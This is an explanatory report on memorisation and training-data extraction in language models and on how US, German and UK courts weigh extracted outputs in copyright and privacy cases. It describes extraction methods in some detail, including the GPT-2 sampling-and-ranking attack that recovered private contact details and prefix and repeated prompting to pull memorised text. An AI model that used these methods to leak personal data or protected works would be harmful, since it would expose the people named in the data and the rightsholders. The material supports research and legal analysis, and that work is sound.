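# Memorisation in language models under copyright and privacy standards: average rates and single leaks

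## Memorisation, extraction and the two legal questions

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text and sometimes reproduce pieces of it word for word. Researchers call the underlying property memorisation. It raises questions of both copyright and privacy, because the reproduced text may belong to someone or contain information about a person. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright, and a growing number of them concern what the models output. Almost all the early research on memorisation dealt with privacy, as Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) point out in *The Files are in the Computer*, so copyright litigants often rely on measurements that researchers designed for another purpose.

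A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The dog barked at the", for example, "cat" may get a higher probability than "moon". A decoding procedure then selects one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a prompt always gives the same output. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can give different outputs. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts so that the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that came next in the training text.

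After training, a language model usually spreads probability across many plausible continuations of a text, but for some passages it gives nearly all the probability to the original continuation. This is roughly what memorisation means in technical terms. Cooper and Grimmelmann offer a definition that lawyers can use. Under their definition, a model has memorised a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Memorisation is therefore a property of the model, whether or not anyone prompts for the passage. **Extraction** is deliberately prompting a model until it outputs memorised training data. **Regurgitation** is the output of memorised training data that the user did not set out to obtain, as when someone asks for help with an essay and receives two paragraphs of a newspaper article.

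Usage of "regurgitation" varies. Cooper and Grimmelmann apply it to any near-exact output, whether or not the user intended it, and court filings tend to do the same. Lemley and Cooper use it only for unintended output. The narrower sense is useful because counts of deliberate extractions and accidental reproductions measure different things. Researchers have studied only extraction in any depth. Lemley and Cooper say the frequency of regurgitation is poorly understood and name only two studies that partly address it.

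### Why a long match is evidence about the weights

Nobody can point to the numbers in a model's weights that hold a given sentence, so researchers infer memorisation from outputs. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, its exhibits included near-verbatim articles from GPT-4. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the argument by saying that if you measure exactly the right part of a toothpick and convert the length into English, you can find that day's lead article there too. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that all the information in the toothpick case comes from the person doing the measuring. The same is true when a user tells a chatbot to repeat a sentence, which works with any sentence. In a real extraction, the output continues with text that the prompt did not contain, and the procedure fails on most other text.

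Lemley and Cooper report that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short snippet of its opening. When they tried the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data, the model produced passable new prose with some of the right character names, but none of it came close to Kadrey's text.

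This inference gets stronger as the passage gets longer, because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. Even if a model gives each correct token a 90% chance, which is very high, the chance of fifty correct tokens in a row is only $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$, or half a percent, as Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. So if a model produces a long and distinctive passage verbatim within a few attempts, it must be assigning those tokens far higher probabilities than it would assign to ordinary prose, and those probabilities come from the weights.

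Short matches are much weaker evidence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), the open model OLMo 2 32B was given Wikipedia passages to complete. It reproduced 10-token endings about 24% as often for passages outside its training data as for passages inside it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were good guesses. Most studies therefore require a match of at least 50 tokens. Even a long match can mislead, because a model can perfectly complete a counting pattern or a repeated phrase that never appeared in training. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) puts such sequences in a separate category. The best evidence is a long match obtained by a procedure that fails on comparable text from outside the training data.

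### The prefix-suffix test

Most measurements of memorisation, including those in many developers' reports on new models, use the same procedure. The tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, and prompts the model with the prefix. The model generates as many tokens as the suffix contains, and the passage counts as extracted if the output matches the suffix exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the common set-up as a 100-token passage split in half.

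Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, define a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contains *s* immediately preceded by a *k*-token string *p*, and the model produces *s* when prompted with *p* under greedy decoding. In their example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If prompting the model with the first four words makes it output the number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

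Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues use a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* as an example. The prefix runs from "They were careless people" to "and then retreated", and the suffix from "back into their money" to "the mess they had made". One run of Llama 1 30B returned the suffix exactly. Another skipped part of the sentence, which would count as a failure under the test. A single yes-or-no result doesn't show this variation, so newer work also reports the extraction probability, the chance that a given prompt and sampling method yield the passage (about 35% here).

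This test has two limits. A successful extraction is strong evidence of memorisation, but a failed one shows little, because another prompt or more attempts might have worked. The tester also needs the source text to write the prompt. Few ordinary users type fifty exact tokens of an article before asking for the rest, so the score, which measures what the weights hold, is a poor guide to what users receive.

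### The GPT-2 study

The founding demonstration, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020; USENIX Security version, August 2021), attacked GPT-2 without a copy of its training data. OpenAI had trained the model, which has 1.5 billion parameters (also called weights), on 40 gigabytes of public web text. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards and the results for it are out of date, but the study showed that "certain worst-case training examples are indeed memorized" even when a model, on average, predicts its training text hardly better than new text. Many people had thought large models safe because that average difference was so small.

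The team generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens in each of three ways: from an empty prompt, from an empty prompt with extra randomness at the start, and from a few tokens of other web text. They then ranked the samples by six measures meant to flag memorised text. Some of the most effective measures compared the probability GPT-2 gave a sample with a separate estimate of how predictable the text was. For example, a sample was a good candidate if GPT-2 gave it a high probability but an ordinary file-compression program could barely shrink it. The researchers took 100 samples from each of the eighteen combinations, 1,800 in all, and searched the web for each one by hand. OpenAI checked the candidates against the original training data. In total, 604 candidates, about a third, were unique memorised examples.

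Much of the extracted text was mundane: 109 pieces of news, 79 log files and error reports, and 54 licences and legal notices. But 46 examples named individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, 16 for businesses and 16 for private individuals. In one case the model output a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all accurate. These details had been online as contact information for a software project. Google Research's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* records that the team got permission from the people concerned before publishing, and redacted the details.

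The 604 memorised samples are 34% of the 1,800 candidates, which shows how well the ranking worked. They are 0.1% of the 600,000 samples generated, which is a very loose lower bound because nobody inspected the other 598,200. Neither figure is GPT-2's rate of memorisation. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) shows how far such a bound can move with automatic matching. In that study, a billion tokens of output from the largest GPT-Neo model, with 6 billion parameters, contained about 590,000 distinct memorised 50-token sequences. Generating 500 times as much text raised the count above 30 million.

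### Model size, repetition and prompt length

Later work identified three main factors in memorisation, and Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured all three with the prefix-suffix test on the GPT-Neo family. They deliberately oversampled repeated text, so their percentages are useful for comparisons but don't estimate rates for a whole training set.

Larger models memorise more. A tenfold increase in size raised the extractable share by 19 percentage points. To check that this was not just because larger models predict text better in general, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models showed no comparable gain.

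Repetition in the training data is the most widely corroborated factor in memorisation, according to *FictionalQA* (2025), and larger models need fewer repetitions. In the GPT-2 study, the largest model reproduced every tested web address that occurred at least 33 times, even though all the occurrences were in a single document. The smallest model reproduced none of them without extra help. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, found the same two patterns in controlled training runs. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, cite an experiment in which models trained on deduplicated data output a tenth as many memorised tokens as models trained on the original data.

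Models can also memorise text that is repeated little or not at all. Prashanth and colleagues found that sequences with fewer than six copies in the training data and no simple template made up 4.49% of what a 70-million-parameter model had memorised, and 11.34% for a 12-billion-parameter model. Many of these sequences were legal or religious texts, possibly slight variants of common ones, so the figures may overstate how much truly one-off text the models memorised. The increase with model size is still a privacy concern, because a sensitive item may occur in only one or two documents.

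A longer prompt can extract more of what a model has already memorised, but it doesn't change the weights. With 50 tokens of context, 33% of the test passages were extractable from the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model; with 450 tokens, 65% were. Small changes in wording can matter as much. When Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with "3.14159", it produced the first 25 digits of pi. When they used "pi is 3.14159", it produced the first 799.

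### Two questions about the same output

In a copyright dispute, the question is whether someone copied protected expression and, often, how much the copying harms the market for the work. A long verbatim match does not by itself establish infringement. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model that outputs an alphabetical list of the fifty US states, or a novel in the public domain, has copied without infringing. A match also does not establish market harm. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that whether a copy can replace the original is a separate question from both memorisation and extraction.

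In a privacy dispute, the question is whether information about a person reached someone who should not have it. Originality and market value do not matter, and the information need not be secret. GPT-2 output contact details that were already on the public web, and Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues still treated this as a privacy violation because it took the details out of the context in which they had been shared. The information can also be short, such as a phone number, which is far less than 50 tokens.

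For privacy, the 16 sets of private contact details extracted from GPT-2 matter most, and a single set is enough to raise the issue. They hardly matter for copyright, since a phone number is a bare fact. A copyright lawyer would look at the 109 news items and ask whose they were, how much of each was extracted, and whether any reader would use the output in place of the original.

Contrasts like this are commonly summarised as showing that copyright law considers average rates while privacy law considers single leaks. The summary has some basis in research practice, since privacy researchers look for the worst case, as Carlini (2025) explains in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*. As a description of the law, it still needs testing, and there is reason to doubt both halves. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found low average extraction rates across a large collection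 of books, but one model in their study had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely. A court could learn very little from the average about a claim over that book. For privacy, saying that one disclosure is enough doesn't settle how probable a disclosure must be before the law expects a developer to prevent it.

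## What copyright law asks about frequency

Under US copyright law, how often a language model reproduces a protected work does not affect whether someone has infringed or the range of statutory damages. Frequency does matter a good deal to fair use, the defence that allows some copying without permission. A court may therefore disregard a figure such as one reproduction per million conversations when deciding infringement, then treat it as central when considering fair use.

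### One copy can infringe

A plaintiff who sues for direct infringement has to prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected expression. When the alleged copy is a model's output, the plaintiff usually has to show that the output came from the work and is substantially similar to its protected parts. Liability is strict, so the plaintiff does not have to show that the defendant intended to copy or knew about the copying. The plaintiff also does not have to show that the copying happened more than once. If a chatbot gives one user the full text of a recent poem, that output can infringe even if no other user ever receives it.

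The limits on this rule depend on what the output contains, not on how often copying occurs. Trivial copying does not infringe, nor does copying facts or ideas, and works with little original expression get weaker protection.

Strict liability leaves open who made the copy. Several music publishers are suing Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over song lyrics. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), a campaign site's report of the filing, the company argues that users cause any lyric outputs. If the court agrees, the publishers will have to rely on secondary liability, which holds one party responsible for another's infringement and is not strict. The court has already let such claims go forward. It found, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), that the publishers had plausibly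 alleged that Anthropic knowingly allowed Claude to output lyrics and profited from it. Frequency can be evidence of knowledge here, since a company whose logs contain the same lyrics every day will struggle to deny knowing about them.

### Damages count works

Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act lets an owner choose statutory damages instead of proving actual losses. The court awards between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know that the copying was unlawful. One award covers all of a defendant's infringements of that work in the lawsuit, so the ordinary range is the same whether a chatbot outputs a protected song once or to a thousand users.

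The number of works, however, multiplies the award. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that the publishers' first suit against Anthropic covers 499 songs. A second suit covers more than 20,000 songs and, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*, seeks $3 billion, roughly the maximum for wilful infringement of each song. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that news publishers suing OpenAI in New York assert 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. Applying the statutory figures to those counts gives the following totals.

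| Works infringed | Ordinary minimum ($750 each) | Ordinary maximum ($30,000 each) | Wilful maximum ($150,000 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $750 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| 499 | $374,250 | $14.97 million | $74.85 million |
| 20,000 | $15 million | $600 million | $3 billion |
| 10.8 million | $8.1 billion | $324 billion | $1.62 trillion |

The bottom row is a calculation, not a forecast. It assumes that the publishers win on every article and that every article qualifies for statutory damages, which depends partly on when its owner registered it. It also assumes that the court counts each article separately, although the statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work.

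A count of reproductions is therefore of little use for estimating legal exposure until testers break it down by work. A thousand reproductions of one song lead to a single award, while one reproduction each of a thousand songs can lead to a thousand awards, totalling $750,000 to $30 million, even though the rate per million conversations is the same in both cases.

Repetition can still affect the amount of damages. When courts choose a figure within the statutory range, they consider the owner's lost revenue, the infringer's profits and the need for deterrence. An owner who claims actual damages instead has to prove losses, which usually grow with the number of copies.

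### How rates enter through fair use

Fair use is a defence, so the defendant has to prove it. The Copyright Act lists four factors for the court to weigh together:

1. the purpose and character of the use;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. the amount used in relation to the whole work;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

All the fair use factors except the second can depend on a model's outputs. The defendant has the burden of proving fair use, so AI companies have reason to put output rates in evidence. In its motion for summary judgment against the book authors suing it in New York, OpenAI (2026) says that at most 0.00007% of ChatGPT conversation logs contain text from their books.

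Under the first factor, courts ask whether a use is transformative, meaning it has a different purpose or character from the original. Developers say they copy books to learn statistical patterns and generate new text, whereas people buy books to read them. A model that often reproduced the books for users would undermine that account, so a low rate supports the developer. The support is limited because the question is about purpose. An occasional accident would be weak evidence of a purpose of replacing the original, but a feature designed to display whole articles would be strong evidence even if few people used it.

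The third factor seems to count against developers because they train on whole works, as the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) argues. But in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind the New York judge, gave more weight to what the public could see. Google had scanned entire books and showed searchers short snippets, and the court focused on how much text the snippets made available as a possible substitute. On this approach, the relevant measurement is how much of each work a user can obtain, which an average over all conversations does not show.

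The Google case is also a precedent for adversarial testing in copyright. The plaintiffs' researchers spent weeks running searches to recover as much of the books as they could. They recovered less than 16% of any book, mostly in scattered pieces. The court treated this as evidence that snippets could not replace the books.

The leading case on the fourth factor is the Supreme Court's decision in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994). Under *Campbell*, courts consider both the harm the defendant has caused and the harm that would follow if similar conduct became unrestricted and widespread. One company's measured rate of memorisation is therefore only a starting point.

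The result then depends on how the court describes the conduct. A hundred companies could train models that very rarely output a short passage without replacing many book sales. But if the conduct is giving users complete articles on request, widespread adoption could replace subscriptions, even if few users make such requests today. The New York parties already disagree about whether OpenAI's conduct was one use or several. The Authors Guild memorandum treats each instance of copying as a separate use that needs its own justification, while OpenAI argues that even its downloading of books was part of a single transformative use.

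### A paragraph and a replacement

Two chatbots can reproduce protected text at the same rate but affect book sales differently. Suppose each does so in a thousand conversations out of a billion. The first gives each user a 150-word paragraph from a 100,000-word novel, and the thousand paragraphs may come from a thousand different novels. A student who receives 0.15% of a book has about as much reason to buy it as before. The second supplies the next chapter of a novel whenever a user asks, so its users no longer need to buy the book. If all thousand conversations involve the same novel, its author may lose a thousand sales.

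In *Authors Guild v. Google*, the Second Circuit accepted that authors would lose some sales because of Google Books snippets, for instance when a reader needed only one fact. It held that fair use fails only if the effect on the market is meaningful or significant. Under that rule, developers can defend occasional short outputs as fair use, provided they can show that the outputs are short and scattered.

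Copying even a short passage once can cause harm. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), *The Nation* had published about 300 words from Gerald Ford's forthcoming memoir, including passages on his pardon of Richard Nixon. *Time* had agreed to pay to print an excerpt first, but it cancelled the deal because *The Nation* had already published the words people most wanted to read. The Supreme Court rejected the fair use defence. A test that records only the length and frequency of matches would miss a case like this.

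### Outputs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

In the same week of June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training language models was fair use. Both ruled for the developer on training, and both relied partly on the model's output to users.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had bought and scanned or downloaded from pirate sites. In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California assumed, as the authors claimed, that each trained model had memorised their works "almost verbatim" and could have recited them if asked. He still held that training was fair use, though keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic used software to filter both prompts and outputs, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy. Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair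 Use Decision* (2025) reports that, on the fourth fair-use factor, Alsup found that training had put neither exact copies nor infringing knockoffs before the public and so would not displace demand for the books.

A high extraction score would not have helped the authors on the record in *Bartz*, since the judge had already assumed nearly complete memorisation. Nobody in the case measured how often Claude reproduced the books. Infringing outputs were not at issue because the authors had chosen not to allege any, and Ropes & Gray's *From Books to Bots* (2025) points out that Alsup expressly distinguished cases in which the outputs might themselves infringe. Courts in Munich and London have differed on the separate question of whether the weights themselves count as a copy.

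In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, and argued, among other things, that Llama could reproduce passages from them. Each side's expert measured this using adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a model reproduce its training data. Mondaq's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports that neither expert could get more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books, and that Meta had given its models further training to stop them from outputting certain text. Legal Newsline quotes Judge Vince Chhabria's finding that there was "no indication" that Llama would generate longer portions that could repackage the books. In the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Chhabria concluded that Llama could not produce enough of the plaintiffs' text "to matter".

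This was a worst-case measure, and it helped the defendant. If a determined expert can get only 50 words, ordinary users will presumably get no more, so the court did not need to know how often they got anything. An expert who extracts a whole chapter has shown that the model can produce it, but the court still has to ask whether readers would obtain it that way instead of buying the book. Inferring that ordinary users will get little also depends on the quality of the attack, because a better one might extract more.

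The finding also covers only books by thirteen authors. The lead plaintiff wrote *Sandman Slim*, the novel that Lemley and Cooper could not extract from Llama. If the claim had concerned the Harry Potter book that they did extract, the court would have seen very different evidence.

Fifty words is also close to the usual 50-token threshold for extraction, so a result that counts as a success in a memorisation study can be too small to matter to a judge deciding fair use. Neither California judge had to decide how much copied output would be too much, because one case had no evidence of such output and the other had very little.

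### Outputs under realistic conditions

Adversarial tests can show what a model is able to produce, but they don't settle how much that ability should count when ordinary users rarely encounter it. Sag (2026), a law professor at Emory University, addresses this question in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which he filed in the New York litigation on 29 October in support of neither party. He argues that courts should judge transformativeness by a model's outputs "under realistic conditions".

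The argument builds on earlier cases about technologies that must copy works to analyse them, such as plagiarism detectors and book search. In Sag's reading, courts found this copying fair because it did not communicate the author's original expression to a new audience and caused no significant market harm. On that view, an output matters because someone receives it, and a passage that appears only when an expert supplies fifty words of the source and tries repeatedly has reached only someone who already had the book.

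This is a good argument about the first factor but a less complete one about the fourth, because *Campbell* also requires a court to consider what would happen if the conduct spread. A method that only experts use today could become common if someone published a simple version, and a reader trying to get round a newspaper's paywall is a realistic user too. Someone relying on Sag's standard would need evidence of how people actually use the product, including those who want free copies. Low rates in ordinary use would support the developer, but they would not rule out harm from a small group who had learned how to obtain full works.

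### Market harm without copied text

In the Authors Guild memorandum, the authors suing OpenAI argue that their market can suffer even if ChatGPT never repeats a sentence of their books. This is the opposing case to Sag's brief, although the memorandum predates it by almost eight weeks. The authors say that OpenAI's models can generate competing books in minutes at a fraction of the usual cost, and that AI-generated books are already diluting the market. They also say that OpenAI deprived them of fees from an existing market for AI training licences.

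Neither kind of harm depends on the rate of verbatim output. A developer that trains on a book without paying avoids the same licence fee whether the model later reproduces all of the book or none of it. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria held that the authors had no right to the market for such licences. The usual objection to counting the lost fee as harm is that the argument is circular. Every defendant who relies on fair use has avoided paying a fee, so if the lost fee were enough, the fourth factor would always favour the owner.

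Chhabria was much more receptive to the first argument, market dilution. The order gives the example of a model trained on copyrighted biographies that can then generate endless biographies. These may hurt sales of the lesser-known ones it was trained on, though probably not of Robert Caro's. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* quotes Chhabria's worry that such books could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed". Meta won because the plaintiffs had barely raised the argument and had offered no evidence for it. *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (Sookman, 2025) reports that Chhabria held Meta's use to be so transformative that the plaintiffs had to "win decisively" on the fourth factor.

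Alsup had rejected the same theory two days earlier in *Bartz*. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which might also lead to an explosion of competing works, and said copyright law is not concerned with this kind of competition. Chhabria answered that teaching schoolchildren does not enable one person to produce countless books with very little time or effort.

The two judges disagree about whether harm under the fourth factor has to come from the plaintiff's own expression reaching readers. The statute refers to the effect of "the use" on the market. If the use is copying books to build a model, a flood of competing books is one of its effects, which favours the authors. But copyright does not protect authors from new works that take nothing protected from theirs, so OpenAI argues that dilution is "not legally cognizable". Sag adds that rights held by individual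 authors are a poor fit for a collective harm. Removing one novelist's books from the training data would probably do little to reduce the flood. *Campbell* offers a partial answer, since a court that considers widespread conduct can look at the combined effect of copying everyone's books.

If dilution were accepted, frequency would still matter, but the evidence would shift to sales, prices and the number of competing works. Matching outputs against source texts would reveal little about any of these. Such evidence can be awkward for the plaintiffs. In the lyrics case, the publishers, including Universal, say that AI-generated lyrics are diluting the market for songs. Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026) reports Anthropic's response that Universal had recently told its investors this was not happening.

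### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, decided a case in which the product never reproduced the protected text. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Ross Intelligence built a rival search engine. Its contractor used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions in about 25,000 training memos, and Ross trained the search engine on those memos. The search engine answered customers' questions with passages from judicial opinions, which are not under copyright.

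Ross designed its service so that none of its answers contained a headnote, but it still lost. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the court that the use was not fair because Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aspired to be a direct competitor. Ross had advertised its service against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. The infringing copies were 2,243 headnotes that had gone into the memos almost unchanged, before any customer typed a question.

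The same court had ruled the other way in April, in a case where the defendant's product routinely displayed protected text. UpCodes runs a searchable database of building codes and republished technical standards that governments had incorporated into law. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that the court held UpCodes had probably shown fair use, because its purpose was to tell people what the law is and the standards body had not proved that the site was taking its market. The product in the later case never displayed the copied text, yet the court did not find the copying fair. In both cases, purpose and competition counted for more than how often users saw protected text.

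*Ross* is a limited guide to how courts will treat chatbots. The opinion notes that the system was not generative AI, and few authors face a developer that copied their work to build a single competing product. The decision also does not bind the courts in New York or California. Commentators disagree about it along familiar lines. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writes for a group that represents copyright owners, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. Still, the decision makes it harder for a developer to argue that a low rate of reproduction is enough by itself.

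### Cases awaiting a decision

The next major rulings may come from New York and from the lyrics litigation in California. In New York, Judge Sidney Stein is considering the parties' requests to decide fair use without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, and the question was still open five days later, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The US government is among those supporting OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation supports neither side. Rijo reports that it considers training probably fair, but thinks that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Text reproduced from fetched pages need not come from the model's memory, so a count of matching outputs that includes it would not measure how much the model had memorised.

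Outputs are central to the California case because the publishers ask Judge Eumi Lee to rule separately that training on the lyrics infringes and that outputting them infringes. In January 2025 the court approved an agreement requiring Anthropic to maintain guardrails against reproducing lyrics, and two months later Lee refused a preliminary injunction because money could compensate for any harm, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*. On 4 November 2026 a judge dismissed the second, larger suit but allowed the publishers to amend it, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

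At a hearing in the first suit on 21 October, Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics produced by Claude might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later, Lee complained of being unable to get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). A complete lyric, a few borrowed lines and a new song in a similar style raise different questions about infringement and fair use, and a single reproduction rate covering all three would not help the judge answer any of those questions.

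## When the model itself counts as a copy

A developer copies text when it assembles training data, and a model may copy it again when it responds to a user. The trained model, a file of weights that the developer stores, duplicates and sometimes distributes, may also count as a copy. If the weights contain a copy of a protected work, making or distributing the model may infringe copyright even if no user ever sees the text. In that case, whether anyone can extract a passage matters much more than how often users receive it.

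Courts paid little attention to the possibility that a model is itself a copy until November 2025, when a court in London and a court in Munich ruled on it a week apart. The London court found no copies in an image model, while the Munich court found the lyrics of nine songs in OpenAI's language models. US courts have not yet decided the question, according to Lemley and Cooper. Those courts have only rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically an adaptation of everything in its training data.

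### The lyrics in *GEMA v. OpenAI*

GEMA, the German collecting society for musical works, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* names three of them: "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach, "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer and "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey. GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two models behind ChatGPT, had memorised the lyrics. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), it claimed that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them verbatim in response to simple user queries. Such queries are much closer to ordinary use than the prompts in the prefix-suffix test.

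On 11 November 2025 the court ruled for GEMA on nearly every point. It found two separate reproductions, one in the models' weights and one in the text ChatGPT gave to users. EU law made the first finding easier, because the 2001 copyright directive covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form.

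The token probabilities supported the same conclusion. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a description of the probabilities for the memorised text as "often close to 100%". If a model had a 99% chance of getting each token right, it would reproduce a fifty-token passage in about 60% of attempts.

OpenAI relied on the EU exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them by computer unless the rightsholder has opted out. The court accepted that the exception covers copying to build a training set (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). But it held that the exception does not cover lyrics that stay in the finished model, because they no longer serve any analysis. Commentators disagree about what this means for training in general. The headline of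 Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) states that the exception "does not help in LLM training", while Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) interprets the judgment as allowing training that does not lead to memorisation.

Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court mistook a side effect of training for copying and so stretched the meaning of reproduction too far. This is a fair worry about a ruling that might restrict all training. It is less persuasive about the nine songs, because whether OpenAI meant to keep the lyrics has little bearing on whether the models contain them. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *GEMA v Suno AI*, 2026).

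### Up to 176 attempts in *GEMA v. Suno*

The same Munich chamber went further on 31 July 2026, in a case about Suno, a service that generates music from text prompts. GEMA sued over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA's prompts contained only the lyrics, the title and a style tag, with nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. Because the output still had the original melody, the court concluded that the melody must have come from the model. Conventus Law reports that GEMA repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times, and that one matching output per song was enough for the court.

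Suno replied that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court answered that GEMA's claim concerned only six songs. Suno also blamed the user for provoking the matches. The court distinguished open-ended prompts from steering prompts, which push a model towards a particular result. It held that repeating an identical prompt does not steer the model, because the model's probabilities stay the same. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards detail but still counts as a copy. It added that the right of reproduction does not depend on whether the copy can play back the work reliably.

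On this reasoning, the extraction rate has almost no bearing on whether the model contains a copy. But GEMA's claim that Suno had made the songs available to the public failed because of the rate. Making a work available means letting people access it when they choose, and the court held that someone who may need 176 attempts cannot do that. GEMA won instead under a broader right of communication to the public, which Suno infringed simply by offering a model that had memorised the songs.

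The court ruled out coincidence by comparing the melodies itself and refused Suno's request for an expert. A memorisation researcher would want a negative control, with the same number of prompts for songs outside the training data, because an accidental match is more likely in 176 attempts than in one.

The court also held that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the mining exception does not cover training on protected works at all. That reasoning would apply to the whole industry, beyond the six songs in this case. The judgment is not final, and Suno can appeal.

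### The narrow question in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in England over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Getty dropped much of its case before judgment. It withdrew its training claim because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK, as Tobitt (2025) reports. It also abandoned its copyright claim about outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

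The remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" that the defendant knew or had reason to believe was one. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Getty called the model an infringing copy because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument on 4 November 2025. On the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs, and she held that a model that has never done so is not an infringing copy.

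This conflicts with the Munich rulings less than it appears to. The German court found that the lyrics were in the models and held that this was a reproduction. The English court found that the photographs were not in the model, so it did not have to decide whether a model that has memorised a work counts as a copy.

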